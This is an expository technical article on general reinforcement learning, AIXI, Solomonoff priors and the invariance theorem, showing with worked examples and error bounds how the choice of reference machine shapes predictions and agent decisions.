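# Universal priors over computable environments and the choice of reference machine in general reinforcement learning

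## Agents, environments, programs and priors

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to act well in an unknown environment. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. General reinforcement learning drops most of the usual simplifying assumptions about the environment. To study what acting well means, its theorists often also ignore how much computation the agent needs.

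The best-known proposal is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts from a universal prior, which gives some positive weight to every environment that a computer program can describe, and more weight to environments with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone must choose a universal computer, called the reference machine, on which to measure length before AIXI can act.

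### The agent and its environment

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

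A policy π is a rule that maps every possible history, including those the agent will never encounter, to the next action, possibly with some randomness. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities can depend on all the agent's past actions but not on its future ones. We write μ for the true environment and ν for any candidate. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each history, which is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation and reward that follow.

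The theory of AIXI assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through actions. This is accurate for a chess program but much less so for a robot, whose processor is part of the world it acts on.

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the latest action. The agent can then forget everything older. Many Atari video games fit this description if each observation combines four consecutive frames. General reinforcement learning assumes neither this Markov property nor full observability, so the agent may have to remember earlier observations, as a shopper in a supermarket has to remember which items are missing at home.

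It also gives up ergodicity, the guarantee that the agent can always return to an earlier state. An Atari game restarts after a loss, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again, and Leike points out that an agent must avoid some mistakes of this kind without a single training example. The number of states can also be infinite. One can make any environment Markov by treating the whole history as the state, but histories only grow, so no state ever recurs, which rules out methods that learn by visiting each state many times.

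The remaining assumption is that the true environment belongs to a known countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For AIXI, this is a class of environments that programs generate. Leike considers this a weak assumption, since current physical theories are computable and a system of finite volume and energy holds only a finite amount of information.

### Value and the effective horizon

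An endless run of rewards can add up to infinity, and then "as much reward as possible" no longer ranks one policy above another. Discounting removes the problem. A discount function attaches a weight γₖ to each step k, and these weights have a finite total. Let Γₜ be the combined weight of step t and everything after it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

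V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × expected sum of γₖrₖ over all steps k ≥ t.

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0, for a policy that earns nothing, and 1, for a policy that earns reward 1 at every step. An optimal policy for ν reaches the highest possible value after every history. Such a policy exists for every environment in the class if the sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent has to look. For a tolerance ε, it is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε, so that at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight falls beyond the next k steps.

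The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₖ is the k-th power of a constant γ below 1. Take γ = 0.9. Seen from the present step, the weights stand in the proportions 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and these add up to 10. The current reward therefore makes up a tenth of the value:

value now = 0.1 × reward now + 0.9 × value from the next step on,

with both terms on the right taken as expectations. The share of weight that lies k or more steps ahead is 0.9ᵏ. This is about 0.052 for k = 28 and 0.047 for k = 29, so for ε = 0.05 the effective horizon is 29 steps. Anything that happens later, however good or terrible, moves the value by less than 0.05.

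Under geometric discounting, the horizon is the same at every age. With weights of 1/k², it grows with age, and for the same ε it is roughly 19 times the number of steps the agent has already taken. A discount function may also fall to zero after some last step m, which gives the agent a finite lifetime.

### Machines, programs and compilers

A Turing machine is a model of computation that Alan Turing published in 1936. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes it as an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and scanned symbol, one operation (write in the cell, or move one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when no rule applies. The input, or program, is the string of bits on the tape at the start.

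Each Turing machine has a finite list of rules that can be written as a string of bits, so all Turing machines fit into one numbered list T₁, T₂, T₃, … A universal machine U takes a number i and an input x, and does whatever Tᵢ would do with x. A laptop is similar, apart from its limited memory, because it can run any software. There are infinitely many universal machines. They all compute the same functions, as do Python, Lisp and many other systems, but they differ in which functions have short programs.

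A compiler translates programs for one universal machine into programs for another. Suppose that V is a second universal machine, number i in the list. Any program for V becomes a program for U when we add a header that encodes i, which makes U simulate V. In Bédard's encoding, if i is n bits long, the header takes 2n+1 bits, regardless of the program's length. The length of this header is the compiler constant. If n were 1,000, the header would take 2,001 bits, which is negligible for a program of a million bits but far longer than a program of ten bits.

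A universal machine can simulate every other machine, but its programs may have to be much longer. Bédard describes a universal machine that takes the original program in unary notation, as a row of ones whose length encodes it, so programs grow exponentially longer in translation. A reference machine must be one on which simulating any given machine adds only a constant to program length.

A program can approximate some quantities from below without being able to tell how close it has come. One example is the share of jobs in a data centre's overnight batch that will ever finish. The share finished so far can only rise, and it eventually reaches the correct value, but nobody can say in general when it has, because a job that is still running may be slow or stuck in a loop. Running a program that halts will confirm that it halts, but no amount of waiting confirms that a program never will,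 and Turing proved that no general test can decide whether a program halts. The difficulty arises even for short programs. A program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn, and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

The share of jobs that finish, as a function of the batch, is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below, but without any known bound on the remaining error. A function is computable if programs can approximate it both from below and from above, since the gap between the two approximations limits the error. For example, π is computable because a program can produce as many correct digits as requested.

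A program that models an environment may produce observations for a while and then stop, and no general test can identify all such programs in advance. AIXI's class of environments therefore includes them. The class consists of the lower semicomputable environments, and in some of these the probabilities of the next observation and reward add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter (2015) mention in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that one could read the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but their argument does not depend on this reading.

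### How evidence changes the weights

For a countable class, Bayes' rule takes a simple form. Give every environment ν a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, with a total of at most 1. Let ν(h) be the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in history h, given the actions in h. The weighted sum of these probabilities over the whole class, ξ(h), is the mixture. After history h the weight of ν becomes

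w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h).

An environment's weight rises if it assigned the actual observations and rewards a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it assigned them a lower one. If it assigned them probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there. A prior weight of zero also stays at zero, so a universal prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight. The value of a policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current weights.

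In an invented example, an agent can press a blue button, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time, or a red one. The agent considers two possible environments, with prior weights 0.3 and 0.7. In the first, red gives a reward of 1 at every press. In the second, the first press of red ends all reward forever. Pressing blue forever has value 0.5 and pressing red has value 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the optimal policy for this mixture is to press blue. Both environments predict the result of pressing blue equally well, so the ratio ν(h)/ξ(h) is 1 for each of them, and after a million presses the weights are still 0.3 and 0.7. If the first environment is the true one, the agent gives up half of the available reward forever and never receives any evidence of it. If the weights were swapped, pressing red would have value 0.7 and the agent would do so at once.

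This example depends on the trap. Suppose that in the second environment pressing red gave a reward of 0 but left blue available. With γ = 0.9, trying red once and then keeping to the better button would be worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.615, which is more than 0.5, and the agent would learn which environment it was in on its first step. A sequence predictor doesn't have this problem, because the next symbol arrives whatever it predicted. An acting agent learns the value of the policy it follows, but Leike stresses that it generally does not learn the value of actions it leaves untried.

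### From Solomonoff to the negative results

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in 1964 as a way to predict how a sequence will continue by weighing the programs that could have printed it. Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently arrived at the underlying measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In 2000 Hutter applied the prior to agents with AIXI, which chooses its actions to maximise expected discounted reward under a universal mixture of environments. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its value averaged over all the environments in the class. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure, provided that the measure and the agent use the same prior.

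The choice of reference machine was an open question throughout, but it seemed tolerable for prediction, because changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. Bédard makes the usual argument for complexity too, that the compiler constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough. An agent, however, may have to decide about the red button on its first step. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machines make AIXI misbehave drastically, and they described their results as "entirely negative". This raises the question of how much of such an agent's behavior, and of what anyone can prove about it, depends on the machine chosen at the start.

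## How programs on a fixed machine become a prior

The construction is easiest to follow with a plain sequence of bits and no agent acting on it. An unknown process prints 0s and 1s, and the task is to give every possible beginning x of its output a probability. Solomonoff proposed running a universal machine on a program whose bits come from fair coin tosses, and giving x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. If all sequences were equally likely instead, the earlier bits would be no help in predicting the next one. Fair coin tosses will practically never produce a thousand zeros in a row, but short programs print them, so they are a fairly likely output of the machine.

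### Random bits on a monotone machine

To print an endless sequence, a machine must be able to keep reading input and writing output, rather than start with a finished program. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, define such a machine, called a monotone machine, as having a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and one or more work tapes for its calculations. The input and output heads move only forwards, so the machine cannot change a bit after printing it.

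A string p is a minimal program for x if the machine has read exactly p at the moment it prints the last bit of x. Write ℓ(p) for the length of p in bits. The coin produces any particular string of that length with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the probability that the output of the reference machine U begins with x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

This function M is the Solomonoff prior of U. A string x has a high probability if it has a short program or a great many longer ones.

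The sum has to leave out programs that are not minimal. Suppose the one-bit program 0 makes a machine print zeros forever. Then 00 and 01 do too, and so do all four three-bit strings that begin with 0. Each length would add another 1/2, and the sum would be infinite. Minimal programs avoid this because they are prefix-free, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^(−ℓ(p)) for any prefix-free set of strings add up to at most 1. Each term is the probability that the coin tosses begin with p, and the tosses cannot begin with two different strings from the set, so the probabilities of these mutually exclusive events total at most 1.

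The headers I(i), which specify which machine Tᵢ U simulates, must also be prefix-free. A random input tape has no blanks, so U must determine where the header ends from the bits themselves. Leon Lang describes one such header in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. It starts with a row of ones followed by a zero, and the number of ones is the number of bits in the next part. That part gives the length of the machine's description, and the description follows. A description of 1,000 bits then needs a header of about 1,020 bits, roughly half the length that Bédard's simpler encoding needs.

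M is not quite a probability distribution. Some inputs make the machine print x and then nothing more, either because it has fallen into a loop or because it keeps reading without printing. These inputs count towards M(x) but towards neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x),

and the difference is the probability that the output ends at x. This makes M a semimeasure. Solomonoff also described a normalised version that restores the missing probability, but it is no longer lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the gap stands for a chance that the world ends, since one could encode such an end in the sequence like any other event.

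### A machine with five programs

An invented machine shows how the sum works. It is not universal, and it prints nothing until it has read one of five codes.

| Code | What the machine prints | Share of random inputs | Contribution to M(01) | Contribution to M(010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… without end | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… without end | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 110 | 01, then nothing more | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
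| 1110 | 1111… without end | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | a copy of all further input bits | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Total | | 1 | 25/64 | 33/128 |

Unlike the others, the last code uses the later input bits as a source of chance. To print 01 with it, the machine needs the six-bit input 111101, which contributes 1/64. Troiani and Murfet call programs of this kind samplers. Samplers let a deterministic machine represent a random process, in this case a fair coin.

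Suppose the first two bits of the sequence were 0 and 1. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(010)/M(01) = 33/50, or 0.66. The probability that it is 1 is M(011)/M(01) = 1/50, or 0.02, because only the copying program can continue with a 1. The remaining 0.32 is the probability that the sequence has ended, which is this large because a program with a code of only three bits stops here. If the third bit is 0, the stopping program is ruled out, and the probability that a 1 comes next rises to 65/66.

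We can also read each row of the table as a hypothesis about the sequence, with a prior weight of 2^(−length of its code). M(x) is then the weighted sum of the probabilities that the five hypotheses give to x, and the prediction of 0.66 comes from ordinary Bayesian updating on those weights.

### From programs to a mixture

The same regrouping works for a universal machine. Every input that produces any output begins with some header I(i), so we can sort the minimal programs by header and take out the common factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, obtain in this way

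M(x) = sum over i of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) × λᵢ(x),

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, on random input, prints something that begins with x. The weights are positive, and by the Kraft inequality they total at most 1.

This sum covers all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because each one is the λᵢ of some monotone machine. Leonid Levin outlined the proof in 1970, and *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) adapts a later, detailed version. The proof constructs a machine for a semimeasure ν from a program that approximates ν from below. Whenever the approximation of ν(x) rises above the share of inputs already assigned to x, the construction assigns more unused inputs to x, chosen from those already assigned to x with its last bit removed. In the limit, the inputs assigned to x have exactly the probability ν(x). The approximation must be from below because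 an estimate that could also fall would sometimes require the machine to withdraw output it had already printed.

The class is harder to interpret than the computable probability measures, which have no gaps, but programs can list all monotone machines, including those that get stuck. No program can list exactly the computable measures, and a mixture of all of them is not itself computable. Sterkenburg describes the move to semimeasures as a formal necessity whose one advantage is that the class contains mixtures of all its own members.

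### Complexity weights and dominance

The second construction starts from the hypotheses and leaves the random input out. List all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and let K(ν) be the Kolmogorov complexity of ν's number in the list, measured with prefix-free programs. The mixture is

ξ(x) = sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x).

The Kraft inequality again keeps the total weight at or below 1, because the shortest programs for different numbers form a prefix-free set.

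The weights 2^(−K) can differ greatly from those given by the headers. For example, the machine numbered 2^1,000 has a binary number consisting of a one followed by a thousand zeros, so Bédard's encoding needs a 2,003-bit header for it. A much shorter program can compute that number, so the machine's weight under 2^(−K) is much larger.

Both constructions have the property called dominance. All terms of the sum are zero or positive, so dropping all but one of them can only make it smaller:

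ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x) for every ν in the class and every x,

where w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)). For M the corresponding factor is 2^(−ℓ(I(i))), for any machine Tᵢ that generates ν. In the table above, for example, the fair coin has weight 1/16, so M gives no string less than a sixteenth of the probability that a fair coin gives it. The factor can be tiny, but it doesn't depend on x, so it stays the same however long the sequence grows.

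Dominance also makes M useful in proofs, because one suitable machine gives a lower bound on M without anyone having to calculate M. Troiani and Murfet use this for statistical models with unknown parameters. They build a single sampler that uses its random input to pick parameter values at increasingly fine resolution and to generate data from them. For every string of data, the sampler's probability is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the parameters. By dominance, M is at least a fixed fraction of that evidence, however much data there is.

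The two constructions dominate each other. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears in the list and ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(M)) × M(x). Conversely, ξ is the output distribution of some machine, so M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ξ(x). Leike and Hutter therefore call them "equivalent, but not necessarily equal".

### How far the definitions agree

Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that, apart from the value on the empty string, the priors obtained by feeding random bits to universal machines are exactly the mixtures with positive, lower semicomputable weights that total at most 1. For a fixed U, its M and its ξ may well differ, but then another universal machine has an M equal to that ξ.

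To find this other machine, they start from the desired weights and choose headers to match. Any weight is a sum of powers of one half. A hypothesis that should have weight 5/8, for instance, gets one header of one bit, worth 1/2, and another of three bits, worth 1/8. A converse of the Kraft inequality guarantees that prefix-free headers of the required lengths exist as long as the weights sum to at most 1, and that a program can assign them while the weights are still being approximated from below. The new machine reads a header and runs the machine assigned to that header.

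Sterkenburg found and repaired a small gap in the published proof. A list with a machine for every hypothesis may not contain every machine, so the resulting machine might not be universal. To close the gap, it is enough to take any universal machine and substitute it for the machine in the list that generates the same hypothesis.

Dominance is a weaker condition than being a Solomonoff prior. Wood and colleagues show that for any Solomonoff prior, the chance that the output ends at x, given that it has begun with x, is at least c × 2^(−K(n)), where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant. This holds because a short instruction placed in front of any program for x can tell the machine to stop after n bits. A Solomonoff prior therefore loses some probability at every step. If we take any dominant semimeasure, set the probability of each first bit to exactly 1/2, and halve all its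 values on longer strings, the result still dominates everything in the class. But it loses nothing at the first bit, so no universal machine generates it. Since the usual convergence proofs for prediction need only dominance, Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of Solomonoff priors are useful.

Because of the agreement between machines and mixtures, choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a set of weights. Sterkenburg's 2015 paper sharpens this by showing that every Solomonoff prior is a mixture over the same standard list of all the hypotheses, so that the priors differ only in their weights, which are computable and total exactly 1. To construct these weights, he first gives each hypothesis a small computable weight, no larger than its original one. He then combines what is left of the original mixture into one composite hypothesis, which is itself in the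 list, and gives the unused weight to an empty hypothesis that never prints anything.

Different sets of weights can also give the same prior. A comment on Lang's article gives an example with three hypotheses, the third of which is an equal mixture of the first two. Weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 yield the same predictions as weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Hutter had argued that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal because, up to a constant factor, no other lower semicomputable weights are larger. Sterkenburg replies that this optimality is "meaningless", because every Solomonoff prior can be written with weights that have the same property. The mixture with weights 2^(−K) is itself one of the hypotheses, so it has some positive weight in the prior. Distributing that weight over the mixture's components leaves the prior unchanged and gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K).

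Lang still finds 2^(−K) the better basis for further theory. The alternative he examines weights each hypothesis ν by the probability that random input begins with any of ν's headers. This makes the regrouping exact, but these weights probably cannot be approximated from below, because no known procedure can check whether two machines generate the same hypothesis. They also depend more heavily on the machine. If a second machine required every header twice, a weight of 2^(−10) would become 2^(−20) and one of 2^(−1000) would become 2^(−2000), so no constant factor could bound the change for all hypotheses. By the invariance theorem, the weights 2^(−K) change by at most a constant factor. The priors over sequences that result from the two weightings also differ by at most a constant factor, so the choice only affects which weights to write down and reason with.

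Sterkenburg's main result is that, taken over all universal machines, a biased coin gives exactly the same set of priors as a fair one. The same holds for any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Solomonoff had supported his prior with two principles that depend on the coin being fair: indifference, since all inputs of the same length are equally likely, and Occam's razor, since shorter descriptions are more likely. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, the six-bit input 111111 has probability 0.53 and the one-bit input 0 only 0.1, so a shorter input is no longer always more likely. Since the set of priors stays the same, Sterkenburg concludes that the connection to the two principles comes from one way of writing the definition and not from the priors themselves. For a fixed machine and a fair coin, shorter programs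 do get more weight, as Lang emphasises, but the machine determines which hypotheses have short programs.

### How little "universal" demands of the weights

Leike and Hutter state the consequence as a lemma about mixing. Let ξ be a universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights w, and let ρ be any hypothesis in the class. Choose a rational q above 0 and a rational q′ of at least 0, with q + q′ ≤ 1. Then

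ξ′ = q × ξ + q′ × ρ

is again a universal mixture. The proof takes one line. The new weights are q × w(ν) for every ν, plus an extra q′ for ρ. All of them are still positive, their total is at most 1, and a program can still approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter prove this for environments that also take actions as input, but nothing in the argument depends on the actions.

So a suitable universal machine can give any hypothesis in the class any rational weight below 1, however long and contrived its program was on the original machine. For example, let U′ read ten bits. If all ten are ones, it runs U on the rest of the input, and otherwise it runs a machine that generates ρ. This gives ρ a weight of at least 1023/1024. U′ is still universal, and the compiler constant for running U's programs on it is only ten bits. By that measure U and U′ are close, even though ρ may be extremely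 unlikely under U and is almost certain under U′.

A universal prior gives every hypothesis a weight above zero, and because the weights sum to at most 1, no more than nine hypotheses can have weights above 0.1. Within those limits, the weight of any single hypothesis can be arbitrarily close to 1 or to zero. Sterkenburg remarks in the 2026 chapter that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors assign to any given sequence "can be literally anything".

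The invented machine with five programs shows the effect on a prediction. Suppose the new prior gives a weight of 0.9 to ρ, the hypothesis that the sequence is a 0 followed by ones forever, and the remaining 0.1 to the old prior M. After the bits 0 and 1, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 0.02 under M and 0.96 under the new prior. If the third bit is a 0, ρ is ruled out, the old hypotheses keep their relative weights, and every later prediction is the same as under M.

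## What changing the machine does to pure prediction

In the last example, the altered prior made one bad prediction, and after the next bit it agreed with the old prior forever. Other pairs of machines don't produce priors that agree so neatly, but if a computable process generates the sequence, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed amount to the bound on total prediction error. The proof uses dominance and one theorem about program length.

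### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two reference machines. By the invariance theorem, there is a number c, the same for every string x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove it, take the shortest program q that prints x on V. Its length is K_V(x). Put in front of it the header h that makes U simulate V. Then hq is a program for x on U, and the shortest such program cannot be longer:

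K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(h).

If U runs LISP, h is an interpreter for V's language, written in LISP. Swapping the machines gives the reverse inequality, with a header h′ that makes V simulate U. The constant c is the length of the longer header. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proved the theorem, and Solomonoff had already given an informal argument for it in 1964.

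The same trick works for whole priors. Every minimal program p for x on V becomes a minimal program hp on U, so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(h)) × M_V(x),

and likewise with U and V exchanged. The ratio between the two priors therefore stays between two fixed positive numbers, however long the string. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, call this "a surprisingly strong statement" and compare it with two coins, one fair and one almost fair. If the second coin lands on 1 with probability 0.51, it gives a run of 1,000 ones about 400 million times the probability that the fair coin does, and the ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. For two machines with 100-bit headers in both directions, the ratio never exceeds 2^100, or about 10^30. The coins pass that figure after some 3,500 ones.

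### From dominance to a bound on error

Now let μ be a computable probability measure that generates the sequence, and let a predictor use the mixture ξ, in which μ has weight w(μ). Before each symbol arrives, the predictor gives a probability for every possible symbol a. Its squared error at step t is

sₜ = sum over a of (ξ(a | past) − μ(a | past))².

By dominance, ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x), so ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w(μ)) for every string x that μ can produce. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

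ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) = sum over t of ln(μ(xₜ | past)/ξ(xₜ | past)).

Then average over the sequences that μ generates. Each term becomes the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence at that step, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never smaller than the squared error. Adding up the steps gives

expected sum of all sₜ ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

With w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.693 × K(μ). *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) uses this constant in stating the result, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. The version in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) has an extra factor of 1/2. For a binary sequence, counting the error in the probability of only one of the two symbols gives this factor, because the errors for 0 and 1 are the same size.

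Because the total error over infinitely many steps is finite, the errors tend to zero, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability 1. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) describes the bound as the key result that justifies Solomonoff prediction "for long sequences of low complexity".

Suppose a predictor for a deterministic binary sequence always guesses the more probable next bit under ξ. Whenever it is wrong, ξ gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(x) shrinks by at least half. But ξ(x) never falls below 2^(−K(μ)), so the predictor makes at most K(μ) mistakes.

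One version of the argument makes no assumption about the source of the data. It assigns a predictor a loss of −log₂ p bits for each symbol, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that arrived. Sterkenburg shows from dominance that on every sequence, a mixture's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of any predictor to which it gives weight w. The prior of another machine is one of these predictors. By the inequality between M_U and M_V, the total loss of the predictor on U is at most ℓ(h) bits more than that of the predictor on V, on any data.

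### A compiler of 100 bits

If μ has a complexity of 500 bits on U, the bound on total squared error is 500 × ln 2, or about 347. If another machine U′ needs a 100-bit compiler to run U's programs, the complexity of μ on U′ is at most 600 bits, and the bound rises to about 416. The increase of 69 is 100 × ln 2, and it is the same whether the data run for a thousand steps or a billion. The squared error of a single step is at most 2, so 69 corresponds to about 35 predictions that were certain and wrong. Averaged over a million steps, it is 0.00007 per step.

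The weight of μ may have fallen by a factor of 2^100, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that weight. The biased machine from the previous section, which gave a single hypothesis ρ a weight of at least 1023/1024, had a ten-bit compiler for U's programs. It therefore adds at most 6.9 to the bound for any μ. The compiler in the other direction, which runs the biased machine's programs on U, has to include a description of ρ and may be very long. Its length does no harm here, because it only limits how much better the biased machine can do than U.

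A predictor can make more errors if they are small. If a bit predictor's probabilities are off by 0.1, its squared error is 0.02, because the error is summed over both symbols. A bound of 347 allows an expected 17,300 such steps, and a bound of 416 allows 20,800.

### What a bounded constant leaves open

If the compiler takes 100,000 bits and there are only 10,000 symbols to predict, the bound grows by about 69,000. No predictor's total squared error can exceed 20,000 on that much data, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Leike and Hutter make the same point about bounds on the number of mistakes. On a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits, every sequence has a complexity above m, so a bound of K(μ) mistakes guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

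A simple change to U produces a machine on which the predictor learns nothing in that time. Let U′ read m bits and then run U on the rest of its input, flipping the i-th output bit whenever the i-th of those m bits is 1. If all m bits are 0, U′ runs U's programs unchanged, so it is universal and has a compiler of m bits. On random input the flips are random too, so 0 and 1 are equally likely at each of the first m steps, whatever the earlier output. On an endless row of zeros, the squared error is therefore at least 1/2 at each of these steps. For m = 100 the total is at least 50, which is most of the 69 that the compiler adds to the bound.

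Making programs longer doesn't always have this effect. If U′ ignored its first m bits, every program would be m bits longer, but there would also be 2^m copies of each. M and its predictions would therefore stay the same, even though the guarantee would be just as weak.

Two priors can disagree sharply about the next bit even when the constant is tiny. Suppose that M gives a run of 1,000 zeros a probability of 1/4, and then gives another zero a probability of 0.999. A new prior mixes M half and half with the hypothesis that the sequence is 1,000 zeros followed by ones forever. The two priors agree within constant factors on every string, and the compiler for M's machine can be a single bit. After 1,000 zeros, the added hypothesis has a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, so the new prior gives a 1 a probability of at least 0.8, while M gives it at most 0.001. If another zero comes, the new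 prior's loss at that step is 2.3 bits higher than M's. Its loss on the earlier zeros was 1.3 bits lower, because it gave them a higher probability, so its total loss exceeds M's by the one bit that the theorem allows.

The disagreement could equally well come after a million zeros. Chernov and colleagues note that M's universality rules out useful statements about its accuracy at any particular step. For simpler classes, such as independent draws from one fixed distribution, the error after n observations is typically of the order of 1/√n. For M, the theorem bounds only the total error and does not determine when the errors occur.

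Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, acknowledge that for any short sequence and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They consider this a problem only for short sequences, and suggest putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data so that the sequence is never short. This helps if the machine is already fixed, because the added text will rule out many of its mistaken hypotheses. It doesn't help if someone chooses the machine after seeing the text, because the construction with 1,000 zeros works after any string. How long a sequence must be to no longer count as short also depends on the machine.

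Earlier data can make the bound much tighter. In an example from Chernov and colleagues, each symbol is a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, and the same random picture repeats forever. This source has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the usual bound allows a total error of 4.4 million, although any sensible predictor would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. They prove that after data x of length l, the expected future error is at most (K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given x. One picture fully determines this source, so after the first picture the bound is only a constant, which again depends on the machine.

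All these bounds also assume that the predictor computes the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only approximate it, as trained neural networks do. If the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mixture to the approximation is at most η bits, the squared error in environment μ is at most about 1.1 × (log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ)). The second term grows in proportion to 1/w(μ) rather than its logarithm. For η = 0.001, the bound is about 1,170 at a weight of 2^(−20), and about 1.2 million if a ten-bit compiler lowers the weight to 2^(−30).

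Li and Teng prove that some approximations do incur errors of this order, in infinitely many environments. They take a string that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under μ, and replace the predictions after it with coin tosses. The resulting approximation stays close to the mixture on average but fails badly in μ. The average extra error across environments, weighted by the prior, is only of the order of η, but that average gives very little weight to the environments that a machine makes complex. The guarantee that changing machines adds at most a fixed amount of error therefore applies to the exact predictor, but not to approximations in general.

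### Does the constant make the prior objective?

Leike and Hutter give the standard defence, that "compression and prediction work for any choice of UTM" (universal Turing machine). Sterkenburg accepts the theorems behind this defence but thinks invariance falls far short of implying that priors based on different machines make the same predictions.

His main point is that the effect of changing machines depends on whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. If two machines are fixed and the sequence then grows, the difference between its complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, goes to zero. But if the sequence is already fixed, the machines can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. A random string of 1,000 bits has a complexity of around 1,000 on most machines anyone would write down, but there is a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit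 program. The second case applies to anyone who wants to know how probable a given body of evidence is, or what comes after it.

Sterkenburg reports that, even with both machines fixed, for any two Solomonoff priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This doesn't contradict the error bound, because every computable μ gives these sequences a total probability of zero. But Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that predictions become independent of the machine does need the assumption of a computable source. Practical forecasters must also use computable approximations, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that none of these behaves in the limit like the priors they approximate.

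McQueen and Müller discuss a theory in which algorithmic probability gives the actual chances of what an observer experiences next, so dependence on the machine would be a serious defect. They therefore count a statement as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, with the machine held fixed as the data grow. They compare this to perturbation theory in physics, which works when some parameter is small, even though "small" has no exact definition. The restriction is consistent, but it excludes a great deal, including statements like "The probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7", because after any finite record of the weather some universal machine gives a very different number. The statements that remain are mostly about limits, totals and orders of magnitude.

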